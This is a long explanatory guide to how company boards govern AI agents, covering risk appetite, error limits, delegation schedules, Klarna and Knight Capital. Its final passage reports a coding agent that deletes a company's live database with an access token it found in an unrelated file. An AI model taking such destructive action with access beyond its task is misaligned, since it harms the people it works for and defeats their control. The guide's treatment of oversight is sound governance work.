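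Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers pay later, launched an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology in February 2024. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled two-thirds of customer-service chats. The number of customer-service agents Klarna needed, all employed by outside contractors, had fallen from about 3,000 to a little more than 2,000. Klarna's own workforce was also shrinking, from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, according to Banking Dive.

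The early results looked excellent. Siemiatkowski said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The average time to resolve a query fell from 11 minutes to two, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Klarna expected to save $40 million in 2024 compared with its budget for contractors, and its filing for a stock-market listing later put the saving at $39 million, as The Information reported. But the newsletter Fintech Takes found in the same filing that customer service and operations costs had fallen from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and then by a smaller amount to $203 million in 2024.

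In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Klarna started hiring freelance agents so that customers could always reach a person. Ivanova reports that it began with two. Siemiatkowski hoped that these freelancers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. In September he told Reuters that the company had spent six months correcting course.

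Klarna kept using the assistant, however. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%. Its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) show that revenue grew 27% on the year before while operating costs grew 16%, and that net profit was $9 million. These figures do not measure whether customers now get better service.

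The assumption that Klarna's measures captured the quality of its service proved wrong. The assistant and human agents had equal satisfaction scores, but this may have made the assistant look better than it was. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, found that it recited documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. If it mainly handled simple questions and left the hard ones to people, the two groups' scores were not comparable.

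A board could have tested this. Klarna still had more than 2,000 human agents, so it could have randomly assigned similar questions to them or to the assistant, then checked over several months whether problems stayed solved and whether customers kept using Klarna. This was within the board's remit, since Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* lists deciding the strategy and regularly evaluating operations against it among the board's duties. Keeping those agents probably also made the reversal cheaper, because Klarna could shift work back towards people without rebuilding a department.

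### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to dismiss 45 call-centre workers and replace them with an AI chatbot, but had to withdraw the plan. One of the workers had spent years helping to train the chatbot, according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, and the bank acknowledged mistakes over respect and support.

In its plan, the bank assumed it could manage without these 45 people. It could have tested this by running the chatbot for three months while keeping all of them in their jobs and tracking call numbers, waiting times and overtime. The test would have cost about eleven years of one worker's pay, which is trivial for a large bank.

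A cut this small would not normally reach the board, and directors should not ask to see every one. They can instead write into the strategy a rule that the company will not dismiss anyone because of an AI system until the system has done the work for a stated period with the staff still available. Executives then apply the rule whether the cut is 45 jobs or 4,500. The rule also gives employees less reason to withhold what they know from a system that might replace them.

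### How far employees' interests count

Directors may take the workforce into account almost everywhere, but company law rarely makes them put it first. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares four versions of the duty to act in the company's best interests:

- In Australia, Ireland and South Africa, the statutory duty does not mention employees. Directors may still consider them, for instance because a demoralised workforce would harm the company.
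- In the UK, directors must "have regard to" employees' interests while promoting the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders.
- Canada and New Zealand expressly allow directors to consider employees but do not require it. New Zealand's government has proposed removing its provision, which dates only from 2023.
- In India, directors must act in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community, and must also protect the environment. The statute does not rank these interests.

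The differences matter less in practice than on paper. According to the article, a UK board's decision would probably survive a challenge if the minutes record even cursory consideration of employees. Courts also decline to weigh competing interests for directors, as an English court did in 2023 when the environmental group ClientEarth, a Shell shareholder, challenged the oil company's climate strategy. South Africa is unusual in letting trade unions and employee representatives sue on the company's behalf. Elsewhere, employees mostly rely on employment law, which governs how a company dismisses people more than whether it may replace them.

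The article therefore urges boards to do more than the law requires by consulting staff early and retraining them where possible. It argues that companies that treat staff badly risk damaging their reputation and the morale of those who remain. The UK Corporate Governance Code supports consultation through arrangements such as a workforce advisory panel, although the article acknowledges that companies can reduce these to a formality.

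The retailer's directors could lawfully close the refund department in any of these countries if they followed employment law and, in India, gave the clerks' interests real weight. They could also lawfully keep it open for another year. The easiest reason to defend for keeping it open is that the company may need the clerks again, and they could take refunds back from the agent within days. That reason weakens as evidence builds that the agent works, and it gives little support for keeping clerks whose skills the retailer no longer expects to need.

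## How much AI risk should a company accept, and how is that written down?

When the retailer's board approves the refund agent, it accepts that the agent will make mistakes. An agent that settles 14.6 million claims a year will pay some dishonest customers and refuse some honest ones, as the clerks did. The directors have to decide how much error the company can bear, and write that limit down precisely enough for executives to know when they have exceeded it.

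### Capacity, appetite, limits and profile

Regulators expect large banks to do this for all their risks, and a widely used set of definitions comes from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Financial Stability Board is an international body that coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries. It wrote the principles mainly for the largest financial institutions, after noting in 2011 that few had a framework they could measure themselves against. Four of its definitions build on one another:

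- Risk capacity is the most risk a firm can take with its present resources before it breaks a constraint. The constraints include capital rules, the firm's technical infrastructure and expertise, and its obligations to customers.
- Risk appetite is the total amount and the kinds of risk the firm is willing to take, within its capacity, to achieve its strategy.
- Risk limits divide the appetite into measurable amounts for each line of business, each category of risk, or each concentration, such as heavy reliance on one supplier.
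- Risk profile is an assessment, at a given moment, of the risk the firm is actually running, before and after its controls.

Suppose the retailer could lose £60 million in a year before breaking the terms of its bank loans. That is the financial part of its capacity. The board decides to accept up to £6 million a year in losses from the agent's wrong decisions, which is less than the clerks' mistakes used to cost. The board sets this appetite far below capacity because the same £60 million has to cover everything else that could go wrong, such as a warehouse fire or poor Christmas sales.

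The executives then divide the £6 million. They allow £4.4 million for everyday mistakes, which corresponds to an error rate of 0.5%. They keep the other £1.6 million for larger incidents, which is enough for three that cost £500,000 each. If reviewers currently find errors in 0.4% of decisions, everyday mistakes cost £3.5 million a year, and that part of the profile is within its limit.

Capacity also depends on people. If the retailer dismisses the last clerks who can settle refunds by hand, it saves on wages but loses expertise that would have helped it contain a failure. Its capacity falls, and a risk appetite that was sensible before the dismissals may now be too large.

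A company should decide its risk appetite first and set its limits from that. If an executive instead adopts the error rate in a supplier's brochure, or the one a competitor uses, the company takes on an amount of risk that no director chose. The Financial Stability Board warns firms against setting limits strictly by comparison with peers or simply adopting the regulator's limits.

Most advice is to add AI to the company's existing risk appetite statement. Kolich's opinion piece for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, *IMHO* (2025), recommends this because boards already know how to use the document. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes similar advice to Singapore's financial firms. The better reason is that AI losses use up the same capacity to absorb losses as the company's other risks. A board can still set different appetites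 for different uses of AI within the statement. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) suggests distinguishing AI agents from systems that only generate content, and tools for staff from tools for customers.

### Wording that a company can breach

No company can violate the statement "We have a low appetite for harm from AI" because nobody has decided what counts as harm, how much of it is low, or who will count it. A usable limit has four parts.

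| Part | At the retailer |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of wrong decisions among the latest 20,000 that independent reviewers have checked |
| Threshold | 0.5% |
| Owner | The head of customer service |
| Required response | Within one working day, send the kinds of claim with the most errors back to clerks. At the next board meeting, report the cause and the date by which the remedy will work |

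One person, the owner, has to act, but someone else should take the measurement, because Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control applies here too. The company should decide on the response in advance, since after a breach there is usually a plausible reason to wait another month. If a specific response had been required by a set date, Boeing's directors would have had something to check when management reported that it was working on the stamping failures.

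A rule without a number can still be specific enough to check. The University of Otago's *AI Governance Policy* (2026), which the university's governing council approved in March, requires staff to manage AI risks "using best-practice frameworks". It would be hard to prove that anyone had failed to do so. But the policy also requires the Chief Digital Officer's approval for any use of AI on confidential or restricted data, and an auditor can check whether that approval exists.

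Some organisations do not intend their statements to be binding. The University of Dundee's *Risk Appetite Statement*, which covers risk in general, describes itself as neither a template for decisions nor "a strict set of limitations". Other statements can be read in conflicting ways. Havens Hospices' *Risk Appetite Statement 2026/27* calls for caution in clinical care and openness to investment in new technology. An AI tool that helped nurses adjust pain relief would involve both clinical care and new technology, so supporters and opponents of the tool could each cite the statement.

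The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) asks departments to define measurable levels of risk appetite, ideally with the departmental board's approval, and calls this the most challenging part of managing risk. Its template offers five levels, from "averse" to "eager", mostly without thresholds. For harm to people and the environment, the "averse" level rules out projects with a "high chance" of affecting well-being or safety. The "minimal" level is meant to be more permissive, but it allows only essential projects with a "low chance" of doing so. Read literally, these definitions would let an averse department approve a project with a moderate chance of harm that a minimal one would have to refuse. Departments should adapt and replace these examples, as the UK Government tells them to.

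General wording is still useful because staff will meet situations that no limit covers. A sentence such as "we do not profit from refunds that customers fail to pursue" would help an engineer decide what the agent should do when a customer stops replying. The Financial Stability Board wants risk appetite statements to explain why a firm takes some risks and avoids others, as well as set figures.

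### Choosing an accuracy setting

In *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, Petro uses examples from health care, such as cancer screening, to argue that decisions about an AI system's accuracy are governance choices, even though they look technical, with consequences for patients, costs and reputation.

Suppose software scores each scan for how suspicious it looks, and a doctor examines every scan that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy scans it does not flag. The table compares two settings for 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer.

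| | 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 85% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 1,485 | 495 |
| Alarms that turn out to be cancer | 6% | 15% |
| Scans classified correctly | 85.1% | 94.9% |

A hospital board that asked only for "accuracy above 90%" would get the setting that misses ten more cancers, probably without knowing it. Software that labeled every scan healthy would score even higher, at 99%, but would find no cancers.

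The more sensitive setting finds ten more cancers but raises 990 more false alarms, or 99 for each additional cancer. It is the better choice if missing a cancer is more than 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Testing the software can't establish whether that is true, because it depends on how much worse a late diagnosis is than some weeks of fear and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, and on what else the hospital could do with the staff time.

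The board should set the principle, because it is responsible for the hospital's priorities and budget. For example, it might accept about 100 false alarms to find one more cancer, provided the hospital can see every recalled patient within two weeks. Clinicians should choose the setting, because the right one depends on the patients and the equipment. In a younger group with only 50 cancers in 10,000 scans, the sensitive setting would raise 199 more false alarms for each additional cancer, so clinicians would need a less sensitive one to follow the board's principle. If the board set the percentages itself, it would have to meet again for every new scanner. If nobody at the hospital chooses a setting, the system will use the supplier's default.

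The retailer has to balance wrongly paid refunds against wrongly refused ones. Suppose its board considers one wrong refusal as bad as five wrong payments of the same size. Let p be the probability that a claim is valid. Refusing the claim then has an expected harm of 5p and paying it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the agent should pay whenever p is above one in six. Directors can debate the five-to-one ratio without knowing how the agent works, and engineers can calculate the threshold from it.

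### What one bad update costs

The agent decides claims worth £2.4 million a day, or £100,000 an hour. At the 0.5% error limit, it makes 200 wrong decisions a day, which cost £12,000, or about £4.4 million a year. This counts every mistake, including wrong refusals, at the average claim value of £60. The company's accounts would show a wrong refusal as money saved, so under a limit on net losses, the agent would seem safer the more valid claims it refused.

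Suppose a faulty update makes 20% of decisions wrong, which raises the cost to £480,000 a day. If the board has capped the loss from any one incident at £500,000, the retailer has about 25 hours to notice the fault and stop the agent. In general, the time available in hours is C ÷ (e × V), where C is the cap, e is the share of decisions that are wrong, and V is the value of claims per hour.

| Decisions wrong | Cost per day | Time until the loss reaches £500,000 |
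|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | £36,000 | 14 days |
| 5% | £120,000 | 4 days |
| 20% | £480,000 | 25 hours |
| 100% | £2.4 million | 5 hours |

If claims double in the January peak, these times halve, so the executives might set a limit of 12 hours between the start of a serious fault and the agent's shutdown.

If the clerks in a department each made mistakes independently in 0.5% of cases, the department's daily total would fall between about 170 and 230 on 19 days out of 20. A day with 8,000 mistakes would be practically impossible. The agent can make that many in a day because the same model and instructions produce every decision, so its errors are correlated.

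An average error rate can hide a short, severe failure. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time all year costs £4.4 million. One that is wrong only 0.1% of the time, apart from a single week at 20%, costs about £4.2 million, but £3.4 million of that comes from the bad week, nearly seven times the cap. A board that limits only the average would prefer the second agent, because its annual error rate is slightly lower. A limit on the time to detect and stop a fault would catch the problem, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate how often faulty updates happen.

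Whether the retailer can meet the limit depends on who checks the agent's decisions and when. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 random decisions from the previous day. If 20% of decisions were wrong, the reviewer would find about 40 errors instead of the usual one, and would almost certainly notice the change. But if nobody reviews cases at the weekend, a fault that begins at 5 p.m. on Friday will have cost £1.28 million by 9 a.m. on Monday. Software that tracks the share of claims paid each hour could raise the alarm on Friday evening, unless wrong payments and wrong refusals cancelled out. The retailer needs both the daily review and the software, along with someone on duty who has the authority to stop the agent.

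Few firms seem ready for this. In late 2025 APRA, Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how some of the largest firms it supervises use AI. It reported that they relied on occasional and sample-based checks, which work poorly for models that change and degrade, and that few monitored their systems continuously (APRA, 2026). It now expects boards to oversee an AI strategy with clearly defined triggers for timely action. An agent can keep running while it makes thousands of wrong decisions. Rich Isenberg, a McKinsey partner, points out in the firm's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks* that technology teams are used to treating a system as healthy if it is running.

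Errors can also be correlated across systems. Suppose the retailer uses one supplier's model to settle refunds, answer customers' questions and sort complaints, each with its own cap of £500,000. A bad update to the model could push all three to their caps on the same day, and the complaints system would fail just as customers began to complain about refunds. APRA found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI. The Financial Stability Board asks firms to take account of compounding risks when they set limits, and to run stress tests on the whole institution as well as on its parts.

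The calculation above assumes a normal number of claims, but fraudsters could submit many more. If they discovered wording that the agent always accepted and submitted 40,000 false claims a day, the loss would reach the cap in five hours. A limit on the total the agent can pay in an hour would help, but a limit on each payment would not, because every false claim could be for an unremarkable £60.

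Guy Gecht, who chairs the electronics company Logitech, described to the McKinsey panel a simple way to find such weaknesses. After another company's faulty software update caused a global outage in 2024, Gecht asked colleagues at two listed companies how they would avoid a similar failure, which led to a review of the companies' crisis plans. The retailer's board could ask how much the last widely reported failure of an AI agent would have cost the retailer, and how many hours would have passed before anyone noticed.

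### Harm to other people

The retailer can reasonably weigh its own losses against its own savings, because both fall to its shareholders. It can't treat customers' losses the same way. If the agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds a day, those customers get nothing from the £5 million a year the retailer saves in wages. The hospital's case is somewhat different, because patients get both the earlier diagnoses and the false alarms, though often not the same patients.

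When the company can repair a harm, the limit should also cover the repair. The retailer might require staff to find and pay wrongly refused refunds within 14 days, and count each one still unpaid after that as a breach.

Some harm cannot be repaired. Suppose a customer tells a retailer's AI agent that a phone charger caught fire and asks for the £20 back. The agent promptly refunds the money and closes the case, and the retailer keeps selling the charger. The refund was correct, so it would not count towards any limit on refund errors. The retailer needs a separate rule that every message about fire or injury must reach its product-safety staff within an hour. Even one failure breaches this rule, and savings elsewhere cannot offset it.

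General risk appetite scales can blur the distinction between different kinds of harm. St Hilda's College, Oxford's *Risk Appetite Statement* (2024) places loss of life and significant financial loss under the same "minimalist" appetite. The college surely does not regard them as equal, and an organisation that wants managers to treat them differently should write separate rules for each.

A statement of zero appetite for harm seldom works. No agent can settle 14.6 million claims without refusing a valid one, so the retailer would breach its statement on the first day, and its staff would learn to ignore it. Zero appetite is appropriate for conduct the company fully controls, such as knowingly keeping money the law requires it to refund. For errors that nobody can eliminate, the board needs to set a limit above zero and require the company to correct the errors that occur.

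Refusing to use AI can hurt people too. The University of Dundee says a statement of risk appetite should address the consequences of not taking risks. Before a hospital board rejects screening software because it misses five cancers in a hundred, it should find out how many its doctors miss without the software.

### How far to trust the numbers

Norman Marks, who writes about risk management and auditing, calls risk appetite a flawed concept that many companies must use anyway because regulators require it. One good reason to doubt the concept is that figures can make a company seem to know more than it does.

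Suppose reviewers check 1,000 refund decisions and find five errors. The observed error rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 1.16%. Everyday mistakes could be costing the retailer anywhere from £1.4 million to £10 million a year. A board paper that gave only the central figure of £4.4 million would mislead the directors, so it should include the range too. If reviewers found 100 errors in 20,000 decisions, the range would narrow to between £3.6 million and £5.3 million, but checking that many would take one reviewer about 100 working days at two minutes a case. Reviewers should also report how often they disagree about whether a claim was valid.

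Scoring systems can be worse than rough estimates. The UK Government has teams score the likelihood and impact of each risk from one to five and multiply the two. A trivial harm that is almost certain then scores five, the same as a rare catastrophe. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 5%, so a one-in-25 chance of disaster gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance. Teams may add weights, but weighting whole categories of risk does not fix this.

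Vague wording still leaves managers with the uncertainty, because they have to decide how many errors a "low appetite" allows and may choose different figures. A numerical threshold can be useful even if it isn't exactly right, because it commits someone to investigate at a known point. The board can also learn from experience that a threshold is wrong, which it can't do with "low". If 0.5% turns out to be too strict, the board will see repeated breaches that did little harm and can raise the threshold.

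The objection is stronger for rare and severe events, because there is no sample to measure. For these, boards should put more weight on limits that do not require a probability, such as the 12 hours to stop a fault and the rule about messages on fire or injury. Directors can also run a stress test by asking what would have to happen for the retailer to reach its capacity of £60 million. A 20% rate of wrong decisions would have to continue for 125 days, which is hard to imagine. A court order to compensate every customer whom the agent had wrongly refused over several years might reach it at once, so directors should spend more time on that possibility.

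Some risks, such as damage to reputation, morale or public trust, are hard to quantify. The Financial Stability Board still expects limits on them that someone can assess, even if only by judgment. The retailer could ask a panel of staff and customers to read 50 of the agent's refusals each quarter, and count the limit as breached if the panel judges that more than two would embarrass the company if a newspaper reported them. The UK Government suggests asking experts and the people affected to score such harms. It also recommends a clear plan for responding if the harm occurs, which it says organisations often overlook.

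The greater danger is that directors focus on the risks they can measure. Future Campus' *AI at the Gates*, a review of how 37 universities treat AI risk, concludes that they manage it where controls are obvious, not where it most threatens their objectives. A university can easily count the staff who have completed AI training, but judging whether students will still pay for its degrees is much harder. A risk appetite statement should therefore name the most important risks that have no metric and give each an owner, and boards would do well to discuss those risks before turning to the figures.

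### Breaches and exceptions

The Financial Stability Board says the head of a business should promptly report any breach of a risk limit to senior management and the chief risk officer, an executive who monitors risk independently of the businesses. The chief risk officer should report any material breach that threatens the firm's overall risk appetite to the chief executive and the board. The board should check that suitable action follows, and internal auditors should check that staff are finding and reporting breaches.

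At the retailer, an error rate of 0.6% would lead the head of customer service to return some claims to clerks and report to the next board meeting. By the time an incident passed £500,000, whoever was on duty would have stopped the agent, and the chief executive would tell the board's chair the same day. Refunds would then be delayed until clerks could process them, so the company also has to know how long its customers can wait.

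A breach can happen by chance, even when no one has done badly. If the agent's true error rate is 0.4%, about one in a hundred samples of 20,000 will still show a rate above 0.5%. Executives who lose their bonuses over every breach have a reason to redefine what counts as an error. The Financial Stability Board wants pay to encourage staff to respect risk limits. A company can do this with less distortion if it rewards prompt reporting and repair, and penalises concealment more heavily than the breach itself.

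Sometimes the company will have a good reason to exceed a limit. The table shows who at the retailer might agree to it.

| Request | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Raise one limit and lower another, within the £6 million appetite | The chief executive and finance director, who report it to the board |
| Raise the £6 million appetite | The board |
| Exceed the £60 million capacity | Nobody, unless the company first obtains more capital or changes its loan terms |
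| Let the agent close safety complaints, or keep refunds that the law requires | Nobody |

Suppose the executives want to try a cheaper model for three months and expect its error rate to be 0.7%. The additional mistakes would cost about £440,000. The chief executive and finance director could take this from the £1.6 million for incidents, but the remainder would cover only two incidents at the cap. The head of customer service, whose budget would benefit from the cheaper model, should have no say in the approval. Every exception needs an end date. If executives have renewed one three times, they have in effect changed the limit, and the board should decide whether it agrees.

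Directors should approve the risk appetite statement themselves. In some firms, executives approve it and the board only notes it. The Financial Stability Board observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better, though this may be partly because more diligent boards insist on approving it.

It is less clear how often companies should revisit their risk appetite. The Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), written for UK public bodies, cites official advice that boards should assess risk continuously. Deneen DeFiore, head of information security at United Airlines, told the McKinsey panel that companies will have to revisit their principles for AI weekly or even daily, instead of each quarter. Reviewing the risk profile that often is sensible, because a supplier's update can change it overnight. The appetite should change much less often,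 because if executives could reopen it every week, they could raise it each time the agent exceeded it.

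## Which decisions may a company hand to AI, and who may hand them over?

A risk limit caps the harm the retailer will accept from its refund agent, but it doesn't specify which actions the agent may take. For employees, companies specify this in a delegation-of-authority schedule, a table of who may approve what and up to which amount. The schedule covers decisions the board has not reserved for itself. At the retailer, a clerk may approve a refund of up to £1,000, a team leader up to £5,000, and the head of customer service anything larger. Under the usual rules, managers may not delegate more authority than they hold, and no one may split a payment to stay under a limit.

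A limit per payment works for people partly because people are slow. A clerk with a £1,000 limit who spends two minutes on each claim settles 240 a day and so can't pay out more than £240,000, however careless or dishonest. An agent with the same limit that settles 40,000 claims a day could pay out £40 million. Employees also know many things that aren't in any schedule, such as that they shouldn't delete an order record to make a complaint go away. A schedule for an agent therefore needs limits on totals as well as on individual payments, and it has to cover actions that nobody thought to forbid a clerk.

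### What Singapore asks of organisations

Some of the most detailed official guidance on setting such limits comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) first appeared in January, and a revised version followed in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA asks organisations to do four things:

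- Assess each use and limit it in advance. The risk depends on how much error the task tolerates, which data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how freely it plans its own work.
- Make people answerable. Leaders, including board members, define the permitted uses and the limits on data. A person approves actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary.
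- Test the agent's whole sequence of steps, introduce it gradually, monitor it, and review significant changes.
- Tell users what the agent may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong, and train staff who work with it.

IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, which a central register links to a person, a department or a supervising agent. An agent's authority should be narrow, limited in time and generally not transferable. Organisations should preferably build these limits into the systems the agent uses, for example by withholding access to a tool, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to use it.

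One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a business software company that sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent resolves the simplest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the example is better evidence that such a scheme is workable than that it is safe.

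### A schedule for the refund agent

The retailer could sort its agent's actions in a similar way.

| Action | Value | Can the retailer undo it? | Effect on people | Can it wait? | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim to the card used for the purchase | Up to £100 | Rarely, but the loss is small | The customer gains | Customers expect an answer in minutes | Acts alone |
| Pay a larger claim, or refuse one | £100 to £500 if paid, up to £500 if refused | Staff can pay a wrongly refused claim within 14 days | Some customers go without money they are owed | A few hours | Acts and reports the same day |
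| Settle a large claim, or close an account for suspected fraud | Over £500, or any account | Partly | An honest customer may be treated as a thief | A day or two | Proposes, and a clerk decides |
| Close a report of fire or injury, delete records or backups, change its own limits, or give another system access | Any | Often not | Possible injury, or lost evidence | Yes | Excluded |

When a case fits two rows, the stricter one applies. For example, the agent may refund £20 for a charger that caught fire, but it must pass the message to product-safety staff and leave the case open.

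Some cases will be unclear. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act alone when the rules allow an action, ask when the case is borderline, and either refer the matter upwards or do nothing when the rules don't allow it. The more serious the action, the surer the agent must be that the rules allow it. If the refund agent is only 90% sure that a message is not about an injury, it should pass the message on.

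Even an agent that only makes proposals can gain real authority because it selects the options and frames the trade-offs, as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues. The retailer's clerks should therefore see the customer's message and the order record as well as the agent's summary.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent permissions greater than their own. The retailer should apply this rule to the total the agent's authority covers, which is £2.4 million in claims a day. If it applied the rule to each refund separately, the head of customer service could hand over all of them, because that manager may approve any one. The board should approve the schedule. Executives can tighten it at any time, but they should go back to the board before moving any action to a less restrictive row. Neither the supplier nor an engineer who has the password to the agent's settings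 has the authority to change its limits. The agent may not decide its own limits while it runs either, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues.

In *Key Questions Boards Must Ask Before Scaling AI Agents*, Hemingway (2026) suggests that boards ask for a one-page authority document for every agent. The refund agent's page would contain its rows of the schedule, a limit of £150,000 on what it may pay in any hour, an expiry date six months away, and the name of the head of customer service, who answers for the agent. A manager named on 80 such pages is probably overseeing very few of the agents, so the number one person answers for has to be limited. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or error.

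### How delegation grows without approval

An agent's authority can grow after the board has approved the schedule, without anyone deciding that it should.

An agent can use another agent's authority to do what it may not do itself. Suppose the retailer's complaints agent, which may not pay anyone, asks the refund agent to send an angry customer £90. The amount is within the refund agent's limit, so the payment goes through, and the complaints agent has in effect paid the customer. To prevent this, the payment system should check the authority of whoever started the request. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes grants of authority that can pass through only a fixed number of agents, and others that are valid only if several people approve. For payments, the retailer should set that number at zero. Where agents may delegate, *Accountable partial understanding* calls for a record that leads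 back to a human and shows what was authorised at each step and on what conditions.

Agents also accumulate permissions they no longer need. For example, an engineer gives the refund agent access to the loyalty-points database for the January peak, and in March nobody remembers to withdraw it. Expiry dates solve this. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent's accountable owner, Alice, lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses automatically. GovInsider's *As AI agents become government actors, who is accountable* reports stricter advice that an agent should start and end every session with no permissions. People usually notice when someone forgets to renew a permission, because it delays work, but they seldom notice a permission that should have ended.

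Small actions can add up to an unacceptable total. If the retailer lets its agent offer unhappy customers a £5 voucher, and the agent starts offering one with every claim, the vouchers cost £200,000 a day, or £73 million a year. Although no voucher exceeds £5, the total exceeds the retailer's risk capacity of £60 million. A limit on the total would prevent this. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company described in IMDA's framework, sets such a limit for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it.

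The refund agent's hourly limit would work the same way. If fraudsters added £100,000 an hour of false claims to the usual £100,000, the agent would reach its £150,000 limit after 45 minutes and stop, having paid the fraudsters about £75,000. The retailer would have to approve a higher limit for January in advance, or the agent would stop in the busiest week of the year.

A supplier's update can give an agent abilities that no one at the company requested. For example, an agent that the retailer's board approved to pay refunds might also become able to change delivery addresses. The retailer should keep new abilities switched off until the agent's owner has approved them, and take any that belong in a new row to the board. IMDA suggests a review when the model or its tools change, and a fuller one when the change is material. The drug company MSD goes further with agents built into suppliers'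 software, by default confining each one to the supplier's own system.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had a limit that could have contained its 2012 failure, but nothing enforced it. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

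Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

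On 1 August, the day the new code came into use, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30 that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages and took no action. Once trading began, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders long after it had filled them. Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

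Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate of buildup, they would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router, and relied on people watching a screen. The screen gave no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

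Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders. A board that hears about a small failure can ask that question without any technical knowledge.

### The market-access rule, and how far it carries over

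The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in 2010. The market-access rule requires brokers to set limits in advance on the total exposure of each customer and of the firm. Their systems must block orders that would exceed those limits, duplicate orders, and orders with implausible prices or sizes. Brokers must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

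The certificate did little good at Knight. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was weaker than certifying that the controls did comply. Correct wording would probably not have helped, because the people who carried out the reviews behind the certificate never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement about an AI agent should first ask someone to try to exceed the limit and see whether the system stops them.

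The rule's main idea suits the refund agent well because every refund goes through one payment system and has a value in pounds. The retailer can therefore block payments above an hourly total without knowing what caused them.

This approach suits many other agents less well. Sending 300 emails, changing two prices and deleting a file can't be added up into a single total. A broker's orders leave through a few gateways where software can check them, while an agent with a web browser and several passwords may have many ways to reach the same result. Knight could also undo its unwanted purchases by selling the shares, though at a heavy loss. A company should not let an agent take any action that the company might be unable to reverse, however much it spends.

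### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting supplier, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also be used to delete live data.

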